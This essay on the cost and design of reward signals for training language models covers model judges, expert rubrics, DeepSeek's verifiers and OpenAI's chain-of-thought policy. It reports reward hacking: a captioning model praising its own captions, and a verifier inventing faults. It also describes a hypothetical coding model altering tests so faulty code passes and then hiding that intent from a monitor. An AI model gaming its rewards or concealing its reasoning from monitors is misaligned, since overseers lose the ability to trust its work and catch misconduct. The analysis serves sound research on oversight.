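Using models as judges removes almost all the human labour from each label. In *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), models both wrote and applied the criteria for judging image captions. Five models described each image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, looked for points that at least three of the five agreed on but the model in training had missed or got wrong. It turned each point into a yes-or-no criterion with a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a small 7-billion-parameter model then checked new captions against the criteria.

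GPT-4.1, another model judge, rated captions from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way above those written by human experts. Huang and colleagues also had a judge of the same size give one overall score based on a reference caption. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on that score learned to earn high scores by praising its own captions instead of describing the image, and it won only 7.8% of comparisons with the untrained version. Saving money on labels can therefore waste the much larger amount spent on training.

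Judging models don't save as much reading as people do. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that calls the judge separately for each criterion, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. The judge therefore rereads the answer each time. Caching, which reuses the processing of repeated text, avoids some of this work. In one test, two judges assessing three research systems on 931 criteria required 5,586 calls.

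Even so, experts would cost far more than the judge. Suppose a short training run has 50 steps, and each step samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts. With 14 criteria per answer, the judge has to give 358,400 verdicts, which would cost $358 at an assumed tenth of a cent each. Experts who took two minutes to read each answer and ten seconds to apply each criterion would need about 1,850 hours, which would cost $166,000 at $90 an hour. Training would also have to wait for them at every step.

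The $358 doesn't include checking the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on university chemistry answers that people had already graded. It matched the human verdict on 78.0% of criteria, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older, smaller model that other researchers had trained on human grades reached 86.8%, so paying for human labels can still be worthwhile. In a separate set of chatbot conversations, Gemini's ratings on graded scales exactly matched the reference ratings only 38% to 58% of the time, but were usually within one step.

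A developer needs human verdicts on roughly 700 criteria to measure an agreement rate of about 80% to within three percentage points. If each criterion comes from a different answer and each verdict takes 130 seconds, the check costs about $2,275 at $90 an hour, more than six times the cost of the judging in the example. A second expert would double the cost of the check. The developer would also have to repeat it after changing the judge, the rubrics or the kind of prompt.

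A cheaper judge can be good enough for some uses, such as ranking systems. In the research test, Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three systems in the same order. The two judges agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts (kappa 0.53). Many of these differences average out in a ranking, but a model in training can learn to exploit them.

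### Relabelling and keeping labels up to date

Adding questions to an old dataset costs much more than asking them during the original labelling, because labellers have to read everything again. By CH-Wang and colleagues' timings, putting 100,000 old pairs through the full procedure would take about 12,600 hours and cost $1.14 million at $90 an hour. Asking for the marks during the original work would have added $90,000. A developer unsure whether it will need separate judgements therefore has a good reason to collect them early, at least for long answers. It could also relabel only a sample, which would cost about $57,000 for 5,000 pairs.

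The cost of redesign matters most for small projects. If redesign cost $150,000, an invented figure, it would add $1.50 to each of 100,000 pairs but $150 to each of 1,000. It would exceed the cost of adding the marks at $90 an hour for any project smaller than about 167,000 pairs. A developer may also have to pay for redesign more than once. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that tutoring, therapy and programming would each need new categories, and that marking passages of text may not suit code at all.

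Labels also become less useful as a model improves, because the model stops making the mistakes that earlier labellers marked. If a developer replaced a fifth of its 100,000 pairs four times a year, the new labels would cost $910,000 annually at $90 an hour. Only $72,000 of that would pay for the marks, and the rest would pay for reading and choosing, which ordinary preference labels also require.

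Rubrics can reduce this recurring cost, because a model judge can apply the same rubric to answers from each new version of the model. But the criteria may need revising during training, as Fan and Yoon's did, and the developer then has to keep paying any experts who approve the changes.

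## Why frontier developers adopt some forms and not others

Labelling cost affects how carefully people do the work, but it explains little about which forms of separate judgement frontier developers choose. Rubrics are the most expensive form because they take far more skilled labour than ratings or marked spans, yet they also have the strongest evidence of large-scale buying.

### What developers buy

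*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) cites people in the data industry who said that AI developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total. Some who had worked on rubrics said that refining one often took ten hours or more. At ten hours each and the $90 an hour used earlier, 100,000 rubrics would cost $90 million in wages, 1,000 times as much as adding span marks to 100,000 pairs of answers.

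The $90 million figure may be too high, since some of these sources sell the data and not every rubric takes ten hours. In *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists of criteria, and each complete task took several hours. At three hours per task, the total would be $27 million, still 300 times the cost of the marks. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, CNN, February 2026) describes Mercor's experts grading answers with rubrics they wrote after consulting others in their field.

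All of this comes from press reports, not from the developers themselves. Mint names OpenAI and Anthropic as past or present clients of Mercor, but workers usually don't know whose model they are training, so they can't say which model a given rubric was used for.

Developers can also buy attribute ratings. One of the workers Dzieza interviewed moved from writing rubrics to judging conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

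Step labels also have buyers, according to circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, which describes a friend's work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend, who was studying maths and philosophy, gave a model a question and its final answer, and the model tried to write the reasoning that led to that answer. When the reasoning went wrong, he marked the first incorrect line and wrote a correct one, and the model continued from there. A complete solution typically took up to three or four corrections. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half his tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25.

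This is a second-hand account of one person's work, though circe trains language models on data of this kind. It's unclear from the essay whether developers use the labels to train process reward models. Developers can also train a model to imitate corrected solutions, which doesn't require a reward model.

Dzieza and Field give a rough industry estimate of more than $10 billion for developers' spending on training data in 2025, most of it by about five companies. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's guide, cites a *Time* investigation that put the figure at roughly $1 billion a year for each major developer. These totals also cover example answers, simulated software and ordinary preferences. The $90 million set of rubrics would be 9% of $1 billion, and the span marks would be 0.009%. None of these accounts mentions labellers marking spans in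 ordinary prose. If developers don't collect such marks, price is probably not the reason.

Suppliers try to save money, and workers told Dzieza that pay and time limits shrank as projects went on. One retail expert had eight hours to write a task that a model would fail, then five, then three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make them fail, and had another chatbot make her prompt sound more human. When budgets are tight, a developer can pay for expert judgement and get some model output instead.

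### Several rewards in one training run

Technical reports are better evidence of what goes into training, because they describe the developer's own model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give this reward for the second stage of reinforcement learning:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

DeepSeek's reasoning reward comes from rules that check answers in maths, code and logic. Its general reward adds a score for format to a score from a reward model. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each on ranked answers, and sorted general questions into two sets, one for each model. Llama 2's tags for risky prompts worked similarly. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the right language. It slightly reduced performance in tests, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning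 easier to read.

OpenAI's accounts of safe-completions and of the April 2025 GPT-4o update also describe separate reward signals. The developers themselves have therefore confirmed that they train with several rewards, but the evidence that they buy rubrics in bulk comes from journalists and suppliers.

DeepSeek included general questions and learned, preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 training steps, because Guo and colleagues found that training longer with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. They also worried that judging each step of a solution could lead to reward hacking.

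### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, but caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. They say that a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that its correctness is hard to judge because models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. They also say that a learned judge of steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process. A process reward model ranked finished answers well, but its benefits during large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation.

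R1's style of reasoning makes steps harder to judge. Its reasoning on 2024 competition problems averaged 8,793 tokens, and the model could abandon one approach and try another. PRM800K's first-error rule suits such reasoning poorly because a model may backtrack after an error, and penalising the error could discourage useful exploration.

The volume of answers is also a problem. Each training step in R1's first stage produced 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions, so fewer than 150 steps would produce as many solutions as PRM800K contains. A reward model doesn't need a label for every answer it scores, but it needs new labels when the model in training starts making mistakes that the existing labels don't cover.

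Reward hacking affects all kinds of learned reward models, including those trained on overall preferences. But in maths, a program that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit.

DeepSeek's argument rests partly on labour costs, because it says people can't label steps on the scale required. But spending more on labelling wouldn't settle what counts as a step or stop a model from exploiting the judge. Guo and colleagues give no figures in this discussion for the benefit or the extra computation, so outsiders can't check how close the decision was.

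### What changed when DeepSeek turned to proofs

Later in 2025, DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that final-answer rewards can't detect faulty reasoning and don't work for many proofs because those have no final answer to check.

Their reward model, which they call a verifier, scores the whole proof instead of each step. Mathematical experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then predict the score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

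This left a loophole, because the verifier could report a fault that didn't exist and still predict the right score. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier was also used to measure this improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are better.

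The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment × quality of self-assessment

Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the model's and the verifier's scores for the model's proof. Quality is the grade for the model's written analysis. The table shows the highest possible reward in five cases, assuming full marks for quality.

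| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns more than claiming success, but writing a better proof earns more still.

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and people took longer to find them. Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. A proof got the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a real fault. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels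 matched expert judgement well, but a flawed proof would still get full marks if every analysis missed the flaw.

The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts graded its proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier's scores. The search took heavy computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision.

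DeepSeek has therefore revised part of its earlier position. It now finds automatic labels good enough for proofs, and it retrains the judge in every round, which it had earlier treated as a reason not to use a judge. It hasn't gone back to step labels. It scores whole proofs, so it doesn't have to define a step. Shao and colleagues didn't test a verifier that scored each step, so their results don't show whether scoring steps or whole proofs works better.

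### Why OpenAI avoids penalising hidden reasoning

DeepSeek's verifier judges a finished proof. A developer could also judge the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as its chain of thought, but OpenAI avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitoring the chain of thought remains useful. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* describes this monitoring as a key defence against misaligned agents.

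Suppose a coding model writes in its reasoning that it will alter a test so that its faulty program passes. A monitor that reads this can flag the cheating. If a grader lowers the reward for such a sentence, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. The grader rewards both equally, but in the second case the monitor no longer has the sentence as evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive.

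This seems to conflict with Lightman and colleagues' view that process feedback is the safer kind because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. The two positions are compatible if developers grade a proof or worked solution that the model writes for a reader, but don't grade the private reasoning that serves as evidence about the model. OpenAI has disclosed its policy on misaligned reasoning, but it is an inference that the policy also discourages the company from using process reward models.

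There is little evidence so far that grading the chain of thought has done harm, so OpenAI's policy is a precaution against a plausible risk. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during the training of models it later released. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that monitoring had become less effective. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis, though discussions with OpenAI staff informed the review. The accidental grading was limited, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately rewarded every step of hidden reasoning.

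Developers differ on whether to score the chain of thought directly. R1's language reward does, but only for which language it is in. That might even help a human monitor, who would otherwise have to follow reasoning that switches between Chinese and English.

### Barriers that money doesn't remove

Expert labels go out of date as models improve. Dzieza reports that developers sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their models can't yet handle, so workers have to find a weakness before they can write criteria. One worker earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly. Developers can pay for new labels as old ones go out of date, but they can't collect labels in advance for mistakes that their next model hasn't made yet.

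Developers' existing preference data gives them a reason to keep holistic reward models, but not to reject rubrics. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told Dzieza and Field that developers still buy the older types of data and that the new types almost complement them. R1, for example, combined reward models trained on rankings with other rewards that came from rules.

Collecting more labels doesn't settle how to weight the scores either. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning works best with a single reward function and poorly with conflicting values. She suggested that handling such conflicts may require a very different approach.

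Human feedback competes for money with tasks that a program can check. For R1, Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites and had a model write programs that generate test cases. They kept the cases that known correct solutions passed and known wrong ones failed. These tests can then score any number of answers without a labeller or a model judge. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. They don't extend this claim to writing, where they say a dependable reward model is hard to build.

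This helps explain which experts developers pay for. According to Dzieza and Field's sources, demand is highest in fields where the work is economically valuable and someone can verify the results. Software engineering comes first, followed by finance and consulting, while legal work has proved harder to verify. Rubrics suit partly verifiable work, where no program can check the whole answer but experts can agree on many of its parts.

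Comedy is hard to capture in a rubric. Mercor hired writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. It could afford the writers, but their criteria could describe only what they themselves found funny. Chief executive Brendan Foody told Gold that people disagree about what is funny, and that the project would have needed experts on how humour varies from place to place.
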